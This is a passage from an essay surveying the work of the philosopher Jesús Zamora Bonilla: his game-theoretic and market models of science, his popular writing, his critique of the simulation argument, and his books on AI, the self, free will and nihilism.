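Zamora Bonilla had described this as a "persuasion game" in 2002, and he developed the idea in "Science as a Persuasion Game: An Inferentialist Approach", published in *Episteme* in 2006. The paper draws on Brandom's inferentialism, in which claims carry commitments, and treats science as a game in which each player keeps a record of what everyone is committed to. If a chemist has accepted that a certain test detects lead and has seen it come out positive, her colleagues can hold her to the conclusion that the sample contains lead, even if that ruins her theory.

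The rules of this game are again a contract. In "Science: The Rules of the Game", Zamora-Bonilla (2010) sorts them into three groups. Entry norms lead from events, such as a test result, to claims, internal norms lead from claims to further claims, and exit norms lead from claims to actions. A set of norms is good to the extent that it leads the community to accept claims that rank high on an agreed scale of epistemic value, while giving each member a reasonable expectation of winning some games. These two criteria correspond to the two parts of the 2002 argument, knowledge and recognition.

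This approach also bears on an objection that Teira Serrano expected from sociologists to *La lonja del saber*. Many, following Wittgenstein, doubt that scientific terms have a meaning independent of their users' interests. If so, scientists could agree on the words of a rule and still apply it however they liked. Teira Serrano suggests that the contract might cover the use of terms as well. An inferentialist has an obvious way to do that, because the rules of inference already give the terms their meaning. But people still have to judge whether a particular inference follows the rule, and Wittgenstein's problem applies to those judgments too.

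Zamora Bonilla developed inferentialism further with two colleagues. In 2009 he and Xavier de Donato applied it to scientific models, which they described as "inferential prostheses", tools that let people draw conclusions they could not reach unaided. In 2015 he and Javier González de Prado argued that a group can have beliefs and intentions without having a collective mind, because others can hold it to its commitments. The three later wrote about degrees of commitment, which matter in science because evidence usually supports a conclusion without proving it. The ministry-funded project ran during this period, from 2012 to 2014.

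He continued to work on economics. His chapter "The Economics of Scientific Knowledge" in Uskali Mäki's handbook *Philosophy of Economics* (2012) surveys the whole field, which had grown beyond the programme offered in a similar handbook in 1998. The field was still small, which Mapping Ignorance attributes to sociologists' suspicion of economics, philosophers' ignorance of it and economists' lack of interest in such a minor topic.

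### The market for scientific lemons

The contract model assumes that scientists can see how good a theory is. In *The market for scientific lemons, and the marketization of science* (2019), Zamora Bonilla considers what they can't see. He starts from economist George Akerlof's famous 1970 paper about used cars, in which a "lemon" is a bad car.

Suppose that buyers would pay €10,000 for a good used car and €4,000 for a lemon, that half the cars are lemons, and that only the sellers know which. Buyers will offer the average, €7,000. An owner who thinks her good car is worth €8,000 will keep it. Buyers realise that only lemons are left and offer €4,000. The good cars have disappeared from the market, although buyers were willing to pay a price their owners would have accepted.

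A scientist who publishes a paper also knows more than her readers. She has seen the experiments, and she could have written many different papers about them, some cautious and some bold. Readers may be able to judge the published paper perfectly well, but they don't know what else she could have claimed from the same results.

Zamora Bonilla compares the papers an author could write by their novelty and plausibility. Novelty is high if the claim seemed improbable before the research, and plausibility is high if it seems probable afterwards. The best available papers involve a trade-off, since at some point an author can make her claim more novel only by making it less plausible. Readers want both qualities and reject papers that fall below a minimum. The author wants her paper to be accepted and also to look important, which depends on novelty.

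The following numbers are an illustration. Readers value a paper at its novelty times its plausibility, and they accept anything above 0.2.

| Possible paper | Novelty | Plausibility | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Bold | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Speculative | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Readers would prefer the moderate paper, but the author publishes the bold one because it is the most novel paper they will accept. If she could choose from a continuous range of papers, she would publish one that only just met their minimum standard. Readers would then get the worst paper they are willing to accept, as Zamora Bonilla had put it in an earlier version of the argument, *¿Es la ciencia un mercado de ideas?* (2008). This result is bad by the readers' own standards, so judging it bad does not require a philosopher to tell them what good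 science is.

The comparison with Akerlof is looser than the title suggests. As Zamora Bonilla says, science has no prices, and undervaluation by readers doesn't drive good papers out of the market. The problem comes from a choice that a paper's author makes and readers can't see, which economists usually treat separately from hidden quality. Zamora Bonilla claims only to use Akerlof's scheme, and his argument works without the comparison to used cars.

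It also qualifies the optimism of the 2002 paper, in which fame-seekers could agree on demanding rules. Here, each author still aims for the least plausible claim that the rules allow. Zamora Bonilla had already drawn a similar conclusion in *Rhetoric, Induction, and the Free Speech Dilemma* (2006): the pursuit of recognition may conflict with cognitive interests when authors can choose their claims without constraints.

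Science has institutions that reduce the problem. Peer reviewers make authors tone down their claims, and replication gives readers some idea of what else the data might show. Zamora Bonilla adds that communities can honour skilful experimenters as well as bold theorists, and can look for other ways to answer the same question so that they depend less on any one paper and can demand more of it. In the 2018 article, he expects scientists to support such institutions because they read far more papers than they write. This is the contractarian argument again, with a better reason for the veil of ignorance, since nearly every scientist is both author and reader.

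However, replication has its own incentive problem. Mapping Ignorance describes a model by Philip Mirowski and Steve Sklivas in which the original experimenter gains when others use a result, gains nothing from a successful replication and loses from a failed one. The experimenter's best strategy is to publish enough detail for colleagues to use the result but too little to make an exact replication worthwhile, so journals have to demand the remaining detail.

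The lemons model has implications for commercial science, although it does not include companies. Zamora Bonilla notes that when outsiders are less likely to check results, authors can get away with stronger claims that only appear to have support. Trade secrecy makes checking harder, and a company with a product to sell also has a reason to favour some interpretations over others. The model therefore supports disclosure and independent testing rather than relying on the market.

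### Is science a market?

Some critics think the whole approach is a mistake. Zamora Bonilla replies at length to two of them, the historian of economics Philip Mirowski and Ylva Hasselberg. Mirowski objects to treating science like any other commodity, because research has to stay open to the unexpected. Hasselberg argues that scientists rely on judgement and shared professional values. She thinks that if they became market agents, they would produce papers to get recognition, instead of valuing recognition as a means to more knowledge, and would stop pursuing ideas that nobody was demanding.

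Zamora Bonilla had already conceded part of this in 2008. He first answered the question in his title with "no", because a company sells its product, whereas scientists usually give theirs away by publishing it. He then answered "yes", because no real market matches the economists' models either, and calling anything a market is partly a metaphor. Markets have norms, and people outside markets make choices, so an economist can study behaviour inside and outside markets in the same way.

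He argues against Hasselberg that rational choice theory doesn't require selfishness. It assumes that people act as if they had consistent preferences, which may include a love of truth. The theory doesn't favour privatisation either, since his own model shows a market failure that may call for collective action. He does see one advantage in competition, because it can break up monopolies, including patent-holding corporations and dominant schools of thought.

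He also says that studying science as if it were a market need not change science, just as studying ants that way would not change the ants. This is his weakest reply, because scientists and their funders, unlike ants, may read economics. He accepts that some researchers might change their values, but doubts that the change would necessarily be for the worse.

The reply about preferences is sound, but if scientists may want anything, the theory predicts little until someone finds out what they do want. In 2018 Zamora Bonilla proposed inferring this from their behaviour, which is difficult. Teira Serrano points out that citation counts, the most obvious data on recognition, include citations made for reasons other than approval, such as pointing out a paper's errors.

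A further objection is that the theory applies to Zamora Bonilla himself, since he publishes papers and presumably wants recognition for them. This doesn't refute him, because his central claim is that people with such motives can still produce knowledge if the rules are good. His readers can also check a mathematical model line by line, which they can't do with a laboratory experiment, but they don't see the other models he could have built from different assumptions.

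In 2008 Zamora Bonilla wrote that scientists with purely social interests would choose a fairly high standard, citing both the 2002 paper and the one with Ferreira. The paper with Ferreira does argue for something like that. But his summary leaves out the 2002 paper's result that scientists who care only about fame want no standard at all if the rule is that the best theory wins.

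## Blogs, columns and books for general readers

Zamora Bonilla's papers on truthlikeness and scientists' incentives are for specialists, but he also writes for general readers about science, religion, the mind, free will, environmental politics and whether life has a meaning. Since 2006 he has directed a master's degree at UNED that trains students in science journalism and communication.

### From a blog to a novel

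By November 2007 he was writing *A bordo del Otto Neurath* ("Aboard the Otto Neurath"), a blog on the website of madri+d, a science network in Madrid. Neurath was an Austrian philosopher and economist and a leading member of the Vienna Circle, which in the 1920s and 1930s tried to rid philosophy of claims that neither logic nor experience could support. He compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea, who can replace any plank but, without a dry dock, can't replace them all at once.

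The name suited a philosopher with a doctorate in economics who wanted to reach the public. Neurath designed picture statistics for general audiences. Moreno Pestaña (2020), in *Otto Neurath*, observes that Neurath remains an essential reference in design and infographics, though economists and sociologists barely mention him. Another article called *Otto Neurath*, in the journal *Arbor*, explains Neurath's view that scientists' decisions to accept a hypothesis always involve "auxiliary motives", such as usefulness or human happiness. Zamora Bonilla similarly argued in his academic work that a theory's score doesn't settle whether to accept it.

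The blog had received "almost a million visits" and was one of the most popular philosophy sites in Spanish, according to an author's note on the bookseller Casa del Libro's website (*Jesús Zamora Bonilla*). The note presents his first novel, *Regalo de Reyes*, as new, so the figure probably dates from about 2013. The novel is an archaeological mystery named after the presents that Spanish children receive at Epiphany. Casa del Libro dates it to 2013, while the publisher of *La nada nadea* gives 2015, perhaps for a later edition. His earlier book *La caverna de Platón y los cuarenta ladrones* ("Plato's cave and the forty thieves", 2011) mixes essays with stories, jokes and poetry. He also co-created TVE's *This is philosophy*.

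He writes an occasional column in English for Mapping Ignorance, where he has published since at least 2014. His posts there include pieces on Kant's ethics, theories of measurement and "plant neurobiology", a field that studies perception in plants. In another post, he traces the legend that Columbus convinced Europeans the Earth was round back to Washington Irving's 1828 biography of Columbus. A more recent series, "Raiders of the lost purpose", examines claims that physics points to a purpose in the universe. He opens it by remarking that every generation of believers feels an "agonising urge" to reconcile religion with science.

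### Are we living in a computer simulation?

His two-part post *Why we almost certainly do not live in a simulation?*, finished in March 2017, answers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 argument. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* states that at least one of the following is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never run many simulations of their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

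The argument relies on counting. Suppose a real civilisation runs 1,000 simulations, each with as many conscious inhabitants as the real world. Then only one person in 1,001 is real, and anyone who can't tell which kind she is should think she is probably simulated.

Zamora Bonilla treats this as an argument that we are simulated, because he finds it implausible that every civilisation dies out too early or that a taboo forbids such simulations for ever. Harris points out in *The simulation argument reconsidered* that Bostrom defends only the three-way claim. Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at about 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers puts it at about 25%.

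Zamora Bonilla begins by comparing Bostrom's argument about simulated people to Bertrand Russell's remark that nobody can refute the idea that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories. One could also say that it began five minutes and one nanosecond ago, or two nanoseconds, and so on, until the Big Bang was only one possibility among an astronomical number. Adding more silly hypotheses doesn't make any of them less silly. That is true, but Bostrom counts people rather than hypotheses. Russell's possible beginnings exclude one another, while a billion simulated people could all exist in one universe, and if they did, their number would matter.

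The main counter-argument, in Zamora Bonilla (2017), is better. Bostrom's confidence in future computers comes from the history of technology in our world. If our world is a simulation, we can't use that history to learn about the world where the computer is running, and the laws of physics there may allow only a handful of simulations. So if the conclusion were true, we would lose the evidence for one of the argument's premises. This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it is not evidence that we are real. A defender can reply that if our evidence is misleading because we are simulated, the conclusion is still true.

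To support the stronger claim in his title, Zamora Bonilla needs reasons to think that such simulations don't exist. He suggests that every technology eventually reaches a plateau, since otherwise the universe should be full of signs of more advanced civilisations. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out several options. One, which he thinks most likely, is that perfect simulations are impossible however advanced a civilisation is. Another is that their inhabitants would not be conscious. Bostrom does address consciousness, but only by assuming that a suitable program could have it.

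Zamora Bonilla then tries to show that a perfect simulation is impossible in principle. Its inhabitants would be able to build a perfect simulation of their own, whose inhabitants could build another, and so on without end, so the original computer would need to hold infinite information. This argument works against perfect copies of a world, but Bostrom's argument requires only simulations good enough that the people inside don't notice. The builders could also switch off any simulation that came to need too much computing power.

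He also argues that people run simulations to see what happens, so information has to pass from the simulated world to whoever is watching. In our universe some information seems to be lost for good, such as whether the last dinosaur to die was male or female. He adds that if someone were watching in real time, we should be able to detect the energy this took. But a programmer can read a character's position from a computer's memory without affecting anything inside the game. The energy comes from the programmer's world, and Zamora Bonilla has just argued that we can't assume anything about that world's physics.

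Zamora Bonilla ends by questioning the picture of knowledge behind the debate. He says Bostrom's argument makes us think of the world as a painting that might be a good forgery. He thinks knowing is mainly a practical activity, like eating, in which people deal with the things around them. He also thinks even virtual reality is part of the material world. This view may ease some of the worry about being simulated, but it hardly affects the probability that we are.

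The post gives good grounds for doubting that we are simulated, but not for its "almost certainly". According to Scientific American's *Do we live in a simulation?*, the astronomer David Kipping later put the odds very slightly in favour of our being real. He added that the odds would shift sharply towards our being simulated if humans ever created a simulation containing conscious beings. Such a simulation would also refute Zamora Bonilla's guess that the technology is impossible.

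### Philosophy without a foundation, and politics without an apocalypse

*Sacando consecuencias* ("Drawing consequences", 2017) presents his general view of philosophy, and its title fits his inferentialism. Zamora Bonilla recommends starting from what people have already found out about the world, society and themselves, and working out what follows for philosophical questions. Descartes did the opposite when he began with the certainty of "I think" and tried to build a complete system on it. For Zamora Bonilla, philosophy has the modest job of helping us understand what we are thinking when we think something. The book's six short chapters cover subjects such as truth, the mind and how to organise society, and each begins with a satirical story.

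In *Contra apocalípticos* ("Against the apocalyptic", 2021) he applies this approach to environmentalism, animal rights and posthumanism, the idea that humanity will soon be, or should be, left behind. He doesn't deny that these movements respond to real problems, but he complains that some of their supporters treat an uncertain problem as proof of a whole ideology, claim moral superiority and offer a false choice between joining them and being part of the evil.

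Some of Zamora Bonilla's arguments follow a position to its conclusion. Environmentalists value animals as parts of an ecosystem, while animal-rights activists value each animal as something like a person. These views can conflict, for example when conservationists want to kill goats that are destroying an island's rare plants. Zamora Bonilla accepts that people should not be cruel to animals, but he rejects the idea that animals are persons. He also argues that vegans cannot live without harming any animals, and that some may be content just not to see the harm. This is an objection to anyone who claims to cause no harm, but a vegan who only wants to reduce harm can accept it and remain vegan.

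The chapters on posthumanism cover the "singularity", the prediction that intelligent machines will improve themselves faster and faster without limit. Zamora Bonilla criticizes both the hopeful and the fearful versions. He had already doubted endless extrapolation in the simulation post, where he expected each technology to reach a plateau.

Zamora Bonilla opposes moral certainty and recommends a weak relativism that applies to values but not to facts. He argues that moral absolutism has done far more damage in history than relativism. An absolutist could reply that the damage came from believing the wrong absolutes, and that calling it damage already requires a moral standard.

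### The self and the computer

*En busca del yo* ("In search of the self", 2022) is subtitled "the myth of the subject and free will". Its main thesis is that the brain constructs our experience, which is no less real for that. The self is also a construction, produced by patterns of activity among neurons and not by a soul. Brains evolved to produce successful behaviour, and a sense of being one person helps with that.

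He uses experiments to show how easily the construction can go wrong. In the rubber hand illusion, a volunteer's right hand is hidden behind a screen while a rubber hand lies in view. An experimenter touches both hands in the same places at the same time, and the volunteer soon feels that the rubber hand is her own. He thinks near-death experiences have a similar explanation. Fighter pilots who lose consciousness under strong acceleration report some of the same sensations, because their brains are short of blood and oxygen.

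The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposes that a physical system is conscious if its parts integrate information, and he calls the amount Φ. Zamora Bonilla objects that this describes only a structure. For example, one frequency may be 90% of the other both in a pair of sounds and in a pair of colours, yet we notice no resemblance between hearing the sounds and seeing the colours. He concludes that what an experience is like depends on the material that has the structure. The example seems too limited to prove this, since sounds and colours differ in many other structural ways.

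Zamora Bonilla discusses artificial intelligence in the chapter "El mito del ordenador" ("The myth of the computer"), where he sides with the American philosopher John Searle. Searle asked readers to imagine answering questions in Chinese without knowing the language. You sit in a room with an enormous book of instructions, look up the symbols that come in and send out the replies it lists. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but you understand nothing. Searle argued that a computer running the same program would understand no more than you do.

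Most critics answer that you are only one component, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system of person, book and notes, just as a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese although no single neuron does. Searle replied that you could memorise the book and do everything in your head, and you still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics think this just puts the larger system inside you. The dispute stems from a disagreement about what minds are. Morandín-Ahuerma (2023), in *Conciencia e inteligencia artificial*, lists Bostrom, Chalmers and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among those who regard consciousness as a property of certain complex information-processing systems. If they are right, Searle's intuition about the person in the room proves little.

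Zamora Bonilla allowed that programs might one day reproduce part of our intuitive thinking, but he supposed that they would have to be radically different from typical AI programs of the time. Since then, language models have come to hold long conversations, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. They are neural networks of a type introduced in 2017, so judged by performance, his prediction looks wrong. The Spanish philosopher Juan Arana (2026) writes that nobody seriously doubts that people have built intelligent machines, but he adds that this success has exposed how ambiguous the word "intelligence" is.

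The progress doesn't refute Searle, who granted from the start that the answers would be perfect. Zamora Bonilla likewise held that no test of behaviour can prove that a machine is thinking rather than appearing to think. But his other work gives him reasons to be less sure. For an inferentialist, understanding a claim largely means drawing the right conclusions from it and taking responsibility for them, and a machine might learn to do that. He could still say that a program in a sealed room lacks the practical dealings with the world that he considers essential to knowledge. That would be a better argument than Searle's, though it would be weaker against a robot that acts in the world.

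He also doubts that anyone will be able to upload a mind to a computer. Extracting the data from a brain intact is impossible now and probably will be for a long time. Even a complete map of the neurons and their connections would not be enough, because we don't know the code, or perhaps the millions of codes, that turn those connections into memories. These are strong reasons not to expect uploading soon, but they don't show that it is impossible in principle, unless he is also right that experience depends on the material of the brain.

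### The case against free will

In the same book he argues that nobody could have acted differently, because the self is a product of the brain and so can't intervene in the chain of causes from outside. When people look back on a decision, they imagine having chosen something else, but they can never show that the alternative was available. He describes their feeling that it was available as an illusion of freedom.

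The point about proof is weaker than the one about causes, because failing to prove that an alternative existed doesn't prove that there was none. Many philosophers, known as compatibilists, would also accept everything he says about causes and still believe in free will. They think people are free when they act on their own reasons and nobody forces them. He is arguing against the idea of a self that could act independently of all causes.

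Christian List, a German philosopher, also tries to keep real alternatives. He thinks that reality has levels, each with its own laws, and that choices belong to the level of persons, not atoms. Suppose that physics is deterministic and that two slightly different arrangements of atoms, *a* and *b*, both count as "Ana is deciding whether to read or go running". Arrangement *a* leads to reading and *b* leads to running. A description of Ana as a person doesn't distinguish *a* from *b*, so at that level both futures are possible.

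Zamora Bonilla replies that if nature is deterministic at the microscopic level, only one chain of microscopic states can occur. Those states fix everything at higher levels, so only one chain of decisions can occur. In the example, Ana's atoms were in arrangement *a*, so she was always going to read. List can answer that "could have done otherwise" should hold fixed only the facts about Ana as a person. They disagree about what to hold fixed, and Zamora Bonilla's choice seems closer to what most people mean when they wonder whether they could have acted differently in that very situation. His reply depends on determinism, which quantum mechanics may contradict, but random events in the brain would not give Ana any more control.

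He returned to the subject in 2025, when the journal *Teorema* published a symposium on *Determined*, in which the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues that biology and circumstances cause all our behaviour and that nobody deserves blame or praise. Consorcio Madroño lists Zamora Bonilla as the author of the symposium's title entry and of a separate paper, "The place of choice and norms in a world of inevitable events". The paper's title raises the question of why we should tell people what they ought to do if they can do only one thing, a question that bears on his years of work on the rules of science. A determinist can answer that rules and criticism are among the causes of what people do. For example, a scientist may handle her data more carefully if she expects colleagues to check them, whether or not she could have been careless.

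### A cheerful nihilism

Determinism is also one of the four supports of *La nada nadea* (2023), along with atheism, relativism (the view that no moral values are objective) and materialism (the view that in the end only material things matter). The title is a Spanish version of Martin Heidegger's phrase "the nothing noths", which Rudolf Carnap, Neurath's colleague in the Vienna Circle, made famous as an example of metaphysical nonsense. Zamora Bonilla defines nihilism as the denial that there are absolute or transcendent values, whether they are supposed to come from God, reason, nature or society, and traces its history through scepticism and positivism.

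The four positions don't support nihilism equally. Atheism removes one possible source of absolute values, but many atheists believe in objective morality, and a determinist can too. Relativism is already close to nihilism, so the case for nihilism depends mostly on whether Zamora Bonilla can defend relativism.

The book's more distinctive claim is that none of this should make anyone miserable, because a life can be worth living and improving without a meaning that comes from outside it. This seems right as far as it goes, since people who enjoy their friends or work don't usually need a theory of value first. But someone who has lost a faith may still feel the lack of meaning as a loss, and an argument that life doesn't need it may not help them much.

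He goes on to defend the society that critics of nihilism complain about. He would rather live in a consumer society with little interest in heroism than in any society its opponents want. As a relativist, he can't say that such a comfortable, unheroic society is better in any absolute sense, only that most people would prefer it if they had to choose, which an economist could test. The year before, he had published an article on one of the best-known of those critics, the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, titled (in translation) "The hell of Byung-Chul Han, or how to get lost in the forest of critical thinking".
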